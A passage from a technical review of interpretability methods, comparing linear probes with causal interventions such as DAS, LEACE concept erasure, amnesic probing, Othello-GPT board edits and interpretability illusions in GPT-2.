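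With 8,000 examples and $\sigma_f = 1$, an unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1, while a direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets 0.25. A penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$ adds 1.25 to each divisor, which reduces the weight on the related direction to 0.19 and the weight on the unrelated one to about 0.0001.

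As $\lambda$ grows further, the differences in variance stop mattering, and the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target. These covariances give the activation pattern of the unpenalised probe, so increasing the penalty gradually turns the probe's weights into its pattern.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first is a small transformer trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol well, the network has to track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. An analyst can calculate these probabilities exactly, and therefore also the correct output after any intervention on them. The second network is Llama-2-7B. They gave it prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", swapped birth-year coordinates between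 people, and measured the loss against the other person's birth decade.

The experiment compared three kinds of direction: an unpenalised probe, the penalised probe that did best under intervention, and a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains on the outcomes of interventions. All losses in the table are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
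|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Unpenalised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Penalised probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, birth year | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Penalised probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the best decoder was the worst direction for intervening. In Llama-2-7B, intervening along it gave a loss of 13.7, the same as with no intervention, which corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades. The typical error was 2.7 decades with the penalised probe and 2.5 with DAS. The penalised probe's direction is within 30° of the DAS direction, although its weights were fitted only for decoding and interventions were used only to choose $\lambda$. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly always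 close to 90° apart, so an angle this small is unlikely to be chance.

Testing a probe on fresh examples does not reliably catch the problem. It did for Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. On the hidden Markov model, the unpenalised probe decoded new sequences about ten times better than the penalised one, but interventions along it had almost no effect. The main experiment on that model used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so its result can't come from sampling noise. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5 per cent of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Rounding errors in the network's arithmetic might produce a variance that small, but Emneby and colleagues do not establish its cause.

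The penalty doesn't simply favour the directions with the most variance. In Llama-2-7B, the highest-variance component has about 6,700 times the variance of the chosen probe's direction, yet the probe gives it little weight. Increasing the penalty lowers the intervention loss only up to a point, after which the loss rises again.

Emneby and colleagues say their theory explains why an unpenalised probe is prone to pointing along quiet directions that the network does not use, but does not guarantee that a penalised probe finds a direction the network does use. The evidence for penalised probes comes from the two experiments. Only one was on a large language model, and about half of the original intervention loss remained in that experiment. The theory also doesn't cover logistic probes, which are more common. Haufe and colleagues had already warned that penalties do not make a decoder's weights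 interpretable, although they tuned their penalties for prediction and not for the results of interventions.

If pushing along a probe's direction does nothing, the network may still use the property. Llama-2-7B responds to birth-year information along other directions, so in this case the intervention failed because the probe had the wrong direction.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

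For a property with two values, such as true or false, the pattern is the difference between the two groups' average activations, called the mean difference. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compares this direction with the weights of logistic probes by shifting activations for false statements towards "true" and those for true statements towards "false". A score of 0 means the shift has no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements just as it treats true ones, or the reverse. When the directions were fitted on statements about cities and tested on Spanish–English translations, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and 0.19 for the two shifts in LLaMA-2-13B, while the mean difference scored 0.77 and 0.90. The gap almost disappeared in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, where the logistic direction scored 0.55 and 0.99 and the mean difference 0.58 and 0.89.

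However, the pushes in this comparison differed in length. Each was just long enough to move its own probe's reading from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. As in the two-unit example, a short step along a probe's own weights can completely change its reading, so the push along the logistic direction was shorter.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at an equal side effect, so that a direction couldn't look more effective just because it disturbed the model more. They steered each model at six strengths and recorded how much this changed its next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then measured each direction's effect at the strength where this unwanted change reached the same small amount.

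They also tested a whole range of directions between the probe and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula has the same form as Emneby and colleagues' fraction. Along each principal direction, it divides the mean difference by the variance plus $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that compensates for noise, and a very large one gives a probe that points along the mean difference. $\lambda$ is measured in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension within the groups.

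Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$ in all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment. There the probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The table gives the steering effect as a share of the mean difference's effect.

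| Property | Model | $\lambda = \tau$ | $\lambda = 10\tau$ | $\lambda = 100\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

A simple model accounts for most of this. It assumes that behaviour responds only to the part of a push along the mean difference. The probe directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along the mean difference, so most of the effect was lost. The model correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, though it underestimated some effects.

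The separation between probing and steering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The evidence that intermediate directions have an advantage for sentiment is weaker. The main experiment used long extracts from reviews for probing but only the opening words for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in two of the three models. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe direction steered almost as well as the mean difference for a third property, whether the model could reach a correct answer to a question. The side effects were equal only on neutral sentences, so they may have differed on the task itself.

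Sadeghi and Becker then transferred directions from one model to another, which shows a more basic difference between reading and steering. A steering vector shifts the activation, whereas a probe converts an activation into a score. If an analyst multiplies one unit's values by ten, a shift along that unit also becomes ten times larger, but a probe's weight on it must become ten times smaller to give the same score. The two therefore need different transfer rules. With the right rule for each, transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes, and transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect.

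Steering a model along the mean difference does not always work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a small evaluation of seven ways to choose a direction for making a model answer correctly more often. None of the seven, which included a probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters, consistently improved the model's success on new questions.

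### Which components of a truth probe matter

A probe direction that affects behaviour can still mislead an analyst who breaks it into parts. Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B under prompts that told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Deleting the whole direction from the activations flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction did affect the model's behaviour. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 components, which they ranked first by how closely each component's direction aligned with the probe, and then by how much small changes in the component shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False".

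The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 components, though chance would predict fewer than one. Deleting 16 shared components flipped 13 per cent of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27 per cent. Deleting probe-only components flipped about 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent.

Ranking components by sensitivity alone worked no better than ranking them by alignment. Deleting the 16 most sensitive components flipped 5.4 per cent of answers, and deleting the 16 most aligned with the probe flipped 6.1 per cent. Both rankings ignore how active a component usually is. A component may be closely aligned with the probe, or have a strong effect when it changes, but be near zero on most inputs, so deleting it has little effect. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 components by their actual contributions to the probe's score, which depend on both activity and alignment, deleting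 them flipped 17.6 per cent of answers. Only 3 of these were among the 16 most aligned. Haufe and colleagues' point that weights are informative only when considered with how their inputs vary applies here too.

The size of the gap is uncertain. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the components on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, deleting shared components flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and deleting probe-only components flipped 8.5 per cent. The result also depends on how many components the analyst deletes. The flip rate for shared components peaked at 31 per cent with 96 deleted and fell to 10 per cent with 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

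Another source of doubt is that the autoencoder's reconstructions had a normalised squared error of 0.21, so its components may miss some of what the model uses. The main results also come from one layer of one model, on one task.

In a test on 800 statements, the flips also went mostly one way, with 86 answers changing from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but 12 per cent of "True" answers flipped, compared with 4 per cent of "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that the components carry evidence for "True". However, deleting them could also have made the model more likely to answer "False" whatever the statement, and a count of flipped answers can't distinguish that from a loss of information about truth.

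## Testing use by changing the activations

A network uses a piece of information if its behavior would have changed in the predicted way had that information been different. Recorded activations can't show whether this is true, and neither can a run on another input, because a new input changes many things in the activations at once. An intervention tests it more directly by changing one part of the activations and leaving the rest as it was.

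### Removing, inserting and adding

Let $h$ be an activation and $w$ a direction of length 1, so that $w \cdot h$ is the activation's coordinate along it. Each of the three common interventions replaces $h$ with a new activation $h'$:

$$\text{ablation:}\quad h' = h + (m - w\cdot h)\,w$$

$$\text{interchange:}\quad h' = h + (w\cdot h_s - w\cdot h)\,w$$

$$\text{steering:}\quad h' = h + a\,w$$

An ablation sets the coordinate to a constant $m$, usually zero or the coordinate's average over many inputs. An interchange sets the coordinate to its value in $h_s$, the activation on a second input. Steering adds a chosen amount $a$ to the coordinate's current value.

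In the three-unit network, only unit 2, which holds the total, affects the output. Setting it to its average makes the output 13.5 on every input, so the unit is necessary for the addition. The interchange in the first section changed the output from 6 to 15, so changing this one unit is sufficient to produce the other input's answer. The effect is also graded: on the input (1, 2, 3), adding 2 to the unit's activation raises the output from 6 to 8, and adding 4 raises it to 10.

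The interchange reveals the most about what the unit holds, because it tests whether the network gives a specific answer the analyst predicted. With an ablation, the analyst predicts only that the network will do worse at something, so they have to compare the effect with that of similar damage elsewhere. An ablation can also miss information the network uses, for instance when the network holds a second copy.

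### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built a comparison of this kind into a test of the language model BERT. They asked whether BERT needs grammatical properties to predict words:

1. Train linear classifiers to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final activations. Their weights give one direction per label.
2. Project those directions out of the activations, so that these classifiers can no longer tell the labels apart.
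3. Train new classifiers on what remains and project again, until the latest ones are within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and measure the accuracy again.
6. Supply the correct labels alongside the cleaned activations and retrain the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

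The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94 per cent. The figures in the table are percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, labels restored |
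|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

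Elazar and colleagues found that probes could decode phrase boundaries from BERT about 25 percentage points better than guessing, but removing the phrase-boundary information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance (about 0.09). They concluded that a property can be easy to decode without mattering to the later computation.

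The correlation is weaker evidence than the result for phrase boundaries, because it rests on six points and uses raw accuracy. A probe for named entities scores 93.5 per cent largely because one label covers 86 per cent of the words. If the properties are ranked by how far the probe beats the most common label, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy is 0.77. That figure is also confounded, because INLP removed very different numbers of directions for different properties. Belinkov also cites a study with the opposite result, in which models' predictions tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length.

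The test's result also applies only to the layer where the analyst removes the property. Elazar and colleagues repeated the test at earlier layers with the target word hidden from BERT. Removing information about where phrases start did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, and removing information about where they end did the most at layer 6. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and still encode them in later layers without using them.

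Some of the errors match what the analysts removed. With the target word hidden, removing coarse part of speech from the final layer cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, but accuracy on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", for example, and "final" in place of "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT predicted to be nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. A general loss of quality would not make this kind of error more likely than others.

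### Erasing less

For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in each activation. Removing as many dimensions at random lowered accuracy almost as much, so the large fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the network uses grammatical relations. INLP removes so many dimensions because it projects out its classifiers' weights instead of the direction in which activations change with the property.

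The two-unit example from the previous section shows the effect. Its activation is $(s + d, d)$, where $s$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $d$ is noise. Its perfect probe has weights (1, −1). Suppose true and false statements are equally common and $d$ averages zero. The table shows the results of different kinds of removal for one true and one false statement, both with $d = 4$.

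| Removal | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4) | (3, 4) |
| INLP, first projection | (4.5, 4.5) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| INLP, second projection | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| LEACE | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

After one projection the two statements still differ, so INLP has to project again, which leaves nothing. Mean projection removes the direction between the two groups' average activations in a single step, but it deletes the noise in the first unit along with the signal. Only the last method leaves exactly the activation that the noise alone would have produced.

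*LEACE* (2023) introduced this method, least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. A linear probe's average score on a group equals its score at the group's average activation. If all groups have the same average activation, the probe's average score is therefore the same for each group, and for any convex loss (the usual kind), variation around that average score cannot reduce the expected loss.

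Many edits equalise the averages, and LEACE is the linear one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, finds the part that correlates with the labels, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. With $W$ for the rescaling, $W^+$ for its reverse, $P$ for the projection onto the correlated part and $\mu$ for the average activation,

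$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

For two groups the formula reduces to quantities from the previous section. If $w$ holds the weights of the unpenalised least-squares probe and $a$ is that probe's activation pattern, then

$$r(h) = h - \big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,a.$$

LEACE therefore measures the property with the probe's weights and subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, the weights (1, −1) give a reading of 1 for the true statement. Subtracting 1 times the pattern (1, 0) turns (5, 4) into (4, 4).

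In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. Each pair of figures gives the word accuracy after removing the property and after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
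| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those two results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. The other two methods removed at most 45 directions, and targeted removal did more damage than random removal every time. BERT appears to use grammatical relations, but removing them with LEACE lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points, not the 87 suggested by the original experiment.

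The choice of method also affects which layer a property seems to matter most in. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test at each layer of BERT, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. LEACE's result is more credible because it removed only 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

### Erasing a property from every layer

A later layer can sometimes rebuild a property that an analyst has removed from an earlier one. Researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere therefore applied the LEACE eraser to every layer in turn. They fitted an eraser at the first layer, ran the next layer on the cleaned activations, fitted another eraser there, and continued through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the original network would not have worked, because each removal changes the activations in later layers.

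Researchers removed part-of-speech information from the activations of four Pythia models and three of Meta's LLaMA models, then measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of new text. For LLaMA-30B, the figure rose from 0.62 to 1.96, while erasing random directions left it at 0.62. For Pythia-12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 for random directions. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between units raised Pythia-12B's figure to 4.69, so using that method alone would have overstated how much the model depends on part of speech.

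Even the LEACE result may overstate how much the model uses part-of-speech information. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone gives a loss of about 2.66 bits per byte on the Pythia text. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should hardly do worse than that, but Pythia-12B did. Some of its loss probably comes from later layers receiving activations unlike any they processed in training. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks that the model's behaviour changes in the expected way.

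LEACE also guards only against linear probes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes can still recover a property after linear erasure. The network's later layers are nonlinear too, so a network that does equally well after the erasure may still be using the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even the linear guarantee covers only a probe's average loss, so a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance. Methods can also erase nonlinear traces to some extent, but *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a trade-off between how completely a method erases a property and how much other useful information survives.

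### The Othello network

Removing a property can't establish what a network would do if the property had a different value. The best-known experiment that tests this uses the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves therefore shows which squares are full, but working out the colours of the discs requires following the whole game.

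Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games of Othello. The training data contained only the names of squares, with no board and no rules. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. To test for memorisation, they trained another network on data that excluded all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

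They then trained probes to decode whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 per cent error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network.

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a successful nonlinear probe has two possible explanations. The network might track the board, or its activations might only record the moves and the probe might have learned enough of the rules to work out the board from them. The untrained network offers some evidence against the second explanation, but a trained network might only store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

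Li and colleagues tested this by editing the board. They chose one square, say a white one, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe read it as black. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the probe's error relative to the edited board $B'$ and $\alpha$ for the step size, each step was

$$h' = h - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(h), B')}{\partial h}.$$

They did this at the position of the latest move, in each of the last five layers. Editing one layer is less effective because later layers also take in information from earlier moves, whose activations still reflect the original board. An analyst who can decode the board from one layer may therefore have to edit several to change the board the network uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the activations as scratch paper, on which many layers both build up the board and use it.

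If the network uses the board its activations encode, then after an edit that leaves $N$ legal moves, the $N$ moves it ranks highest should be the legal ones. Over 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors, counting both wrong and missing moves, fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned responses to those boards from its training games, so it must apply something like the rules to whatever board its activations encode.

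The first experiment showed that the network uses its representation of the board, but Li and colleagues wrongly concluded that this representation was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent using the original labels.

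The labels matter because converting between the two descriptions takes an exclusive-or with whose turn it is. If a coordinate is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then +1 means black on black's turns and white on white's turns. Over a whole game the coordinate is therefore uncorrelated with black, so a linear probe for black can't use it. A nonlinear probe can combine the coordinate with whose turn it is, and the first probes presumably did this.

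The new directions also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activation at each layer, without a step-by-step search. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. In this case, the direction that decodes the property can also be used to change it.

But the board doesn't account for everything the network does. In the second half of a game, an analyst can often decode the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. The network can't be deriving those moves from a finished board, so it probably has shortcuts for late positions, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses one route to its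 answer without ruling out others.

Later studies have mostly supported the "mine" and "yours" account. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared probe scores with what simple facts about the input already predict. The linear score for black and white reflected little more than which squares hold discs, while the score for "mine" and "yours" was well above what such facts predict. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven types of language model on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy by an unsupervised method. These two results show that the information can be decoded from the models, but not whether the models use it.

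*MetaOthello* (2026) changed the activations of networks that had learned more than one version of Othello's rules. Probes fitted on one version could edit the network's representation of the board in another almost as well as that version's own probes, even when the two sets of probe directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit along one direction therefore doesn't show that the network uses exactly that direction.

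### Where decoding and intervention disagree

The image-counting model in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* shows the opposite of the Othello result. A linear probe could accurately recover the count from object patches only in the final layers, where those patches no longer influenced the answer. The model has 12 layers and counts between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid with perfect accuracy. It has one activation for each image patch and another for the CLS token, from which it computes its final answer.

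The main experiment uses two images, one with objects A and B and one with only A. Replacing A's middle-layer activation in the one-object image with its activation from the two-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Object A is in both images, so information about A alone could not have had this effect. Its activation must also carry information about the rest of the image.

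Probes could also decode the count from the CLS token with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping its activations changed the answer only in the last few layers. One explanation is that the model is still adding information to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later layers overwrite the effect of an early swap.

Swapping an activation from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the model's answer to 2 but never to 3. So the middle-layer patches influence the count in the predicted direction without containing the exact total. The study covered 20 pairs of simple images and a single trained model, which is enough to show that the two measures can give different results but not how often they do.

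### From weak decodability to steerability

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues propose three grades of evidence that a network represents a property. They studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The property they chose was task progress, which they measured as the fraction of the task's time remaining.

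Let $\zeta(x)$ be the property's value on input $x$, $h(x)$ the activation, and $\varphi(h) = w \cdot h + b$ a linear probe. A property is *weakly decodable* if $\varphi(h(x))$ predicts $\zeta(x)$ with low average error on new examples similar to the probe's training data. The probe can meet this definition by relying on anything that correlates with the property in those examples.

*Strong decodability* requires the same probe to stay accurate when someone deliberately changes the factors on which the property depends. If $T$ is such a change, for instance naming a different object in the instruction, then the average of

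$$\mathcal{L}\big(\varphi(h(T(x))),\; \zeta(T(x))\big)$$

has to be low, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the size of the error. A probe that had merely learned how the scene usually looks would fail this test.

*Steerability* requires an intervention. The analyst moves the original activation along the probe's weights until the probe reads the value that the changed input would give:

$$\tilde h(x) = h(x) + \frac{\zeta(T(x)) - \zeta(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

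The model should then act the same from $\tilde h(x)$ as it does on the changed input $T(x)$. This makes the counterfactual definition of use measurable.

Properties do not always meet the three grades in order. In the counting model, patching middle-layer activations changed the answer, although the count was barely decodable from those activations.

In the robot model, a probe on the first layer decoded progress, explaining 95 per cent of its variance. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced "pear" with "apple" in an instruction and left the images alone, the probe's output hardly changed, though the arm was making no progress towards an apple. They then trained a second probe, at layer 10, and included examples with altered instructions, all labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but it explained only 33 per cent of the variance in normal runs. Bhardwaj and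 colleagues count this as strong decodability, but it is a weaker result by their own definition, which requires the original probe to work after the change without retraining.

The second probe's success also doesn't mean that the robot acts on the information. In a separate test, the arm still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes where the instruction was changed to name a different one. Evidently, the activations can differ between matching and mismatched instructions without that difference affecting the robot's behaviour.

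Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer the model by shifting the first layer's activation by the equivalent of 20 per cent of the task, but the readings from probes at later layers did not change. The resulting actions were also far from those the robot should have taken at the later point. The researchers concluded that progress is not steerable, but acknowledged that they had tried only one direction, one layer and one size of shift. The direction came from the first-layer probe, so the model may still use progress along another direction, as Llama-2-7B did with birth years.

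The same first-layer probe was still useful as a monitor. When the camera images were blurred or partly blocked, the probe's estimate of progress stalled. An alarm based on these stalls separated disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks held out from the comparison.

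## When an intervention gives the wrong answer

An interchange intervention can change a network's output just as an analyst predicted even though the swapped direction plays no part in a normal run. An ablation can leave the output almost unchanged even though the network relied on the deleted component. Both errors are possible because the output also depends on how the rest of the network responds to the change.

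### A swap through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network that copies a number $x$ from its input to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Unit 3 carries $x$ to the output. Unit 1 also holds $x$, but its output weight is zero. Unit 2 has a large output weight, but its activation is zero on every input.

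The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ mixes units 1 and 2 equally. We swap the coordinate along $v$ from a run on input 1 into a run on input −1. The activations in these runs are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), so their coordinates along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$ to the second activation. The new activation is (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

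| Swapped from the run on 1 into the run on −1 | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Unit 2 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Unit 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Swapping unit 1 or unit 2 alone has no effect, but swapping the mixture of them gives the other input's output for every pair of inputs. The two runs differ in unit 1, and the swap turns that difference into activity in unit 2. An analyst who looked only at outputs would conclude that the mixture carries $x$, although unit 3 carries $x$ in normal runs and still holds −1 after the swap. Makelov and colleagues call unit 2 a dormant pathway and the misleading result an interpretability illusion.

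### The same effect in GPT-2

They looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the name that appears only once. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, then use that position to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

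Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find two directions for the order of the names, one in that MLP's hidden units and one in the residual stream. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation can't affect anything later. They split each direction into a part that later steps can read and a part that later steps can't. For the residual stream, they counted as readable whatever three of the name movers read.

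The table shows how much each swap reduced the difference in logits between the correct name and the repeated one, as a percentage of the original difference. A value above 100 means the repeated name had the higher logit on average, which was the aim of the swap.

| What they swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| DAS direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
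| Readable part of the direction | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Unreadable part | 0 | 13.9 |

The MLP direction had a much larger effect than the whole MLP activation. Removing the unreadable part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about the order of names.

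Similar directions exist in the larger GPT2-XL, where a swap along one of them could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits had almost the same effect as an intervention along one direction that relied on an unreadable part. A successful edit is therefore not good evidence of where a model stores a fact.

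### What counts as an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the unreadable part can also make a good direction fail. In the copying network, the direction of unit 3 is (0, 0, 1), which divides into an unreadable part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping unit 3 from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping only the readable part produces 20 per cent of that change, giving an output of 1.8.

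That figure depends on leaving the readable part shorter than length 1. If an analyst rescales it to length 1, as in an ordinary swap, the output becomes 5. For the mixed direction (1, 1, 0), the readable part keeps 40 per cent of the effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling. Neither version of the test singles out the dormant pathway here, because the network's one output depends on only one direction. The test can distinguish directions better in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

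Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that networks often spread information over many units, and that nothing in training keeps this variation out of dimensions that don't affect later layers. A direction that follows how activations vary will therefore usually have a component in those dimensions. In their view, a swap along such a direction reveals a fact about the network's causal structure, and a network can copy its input in more than one way, just as $x - x + x$ equals $x$. They would instead reject a direction that fails to predict behaviour. Swapping along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they count as finding nothing. They also criticise the GPT2-XL experiment for training each direction on a single pair of facts, since a direction could pass the test by making the model repeat the other run's answer.

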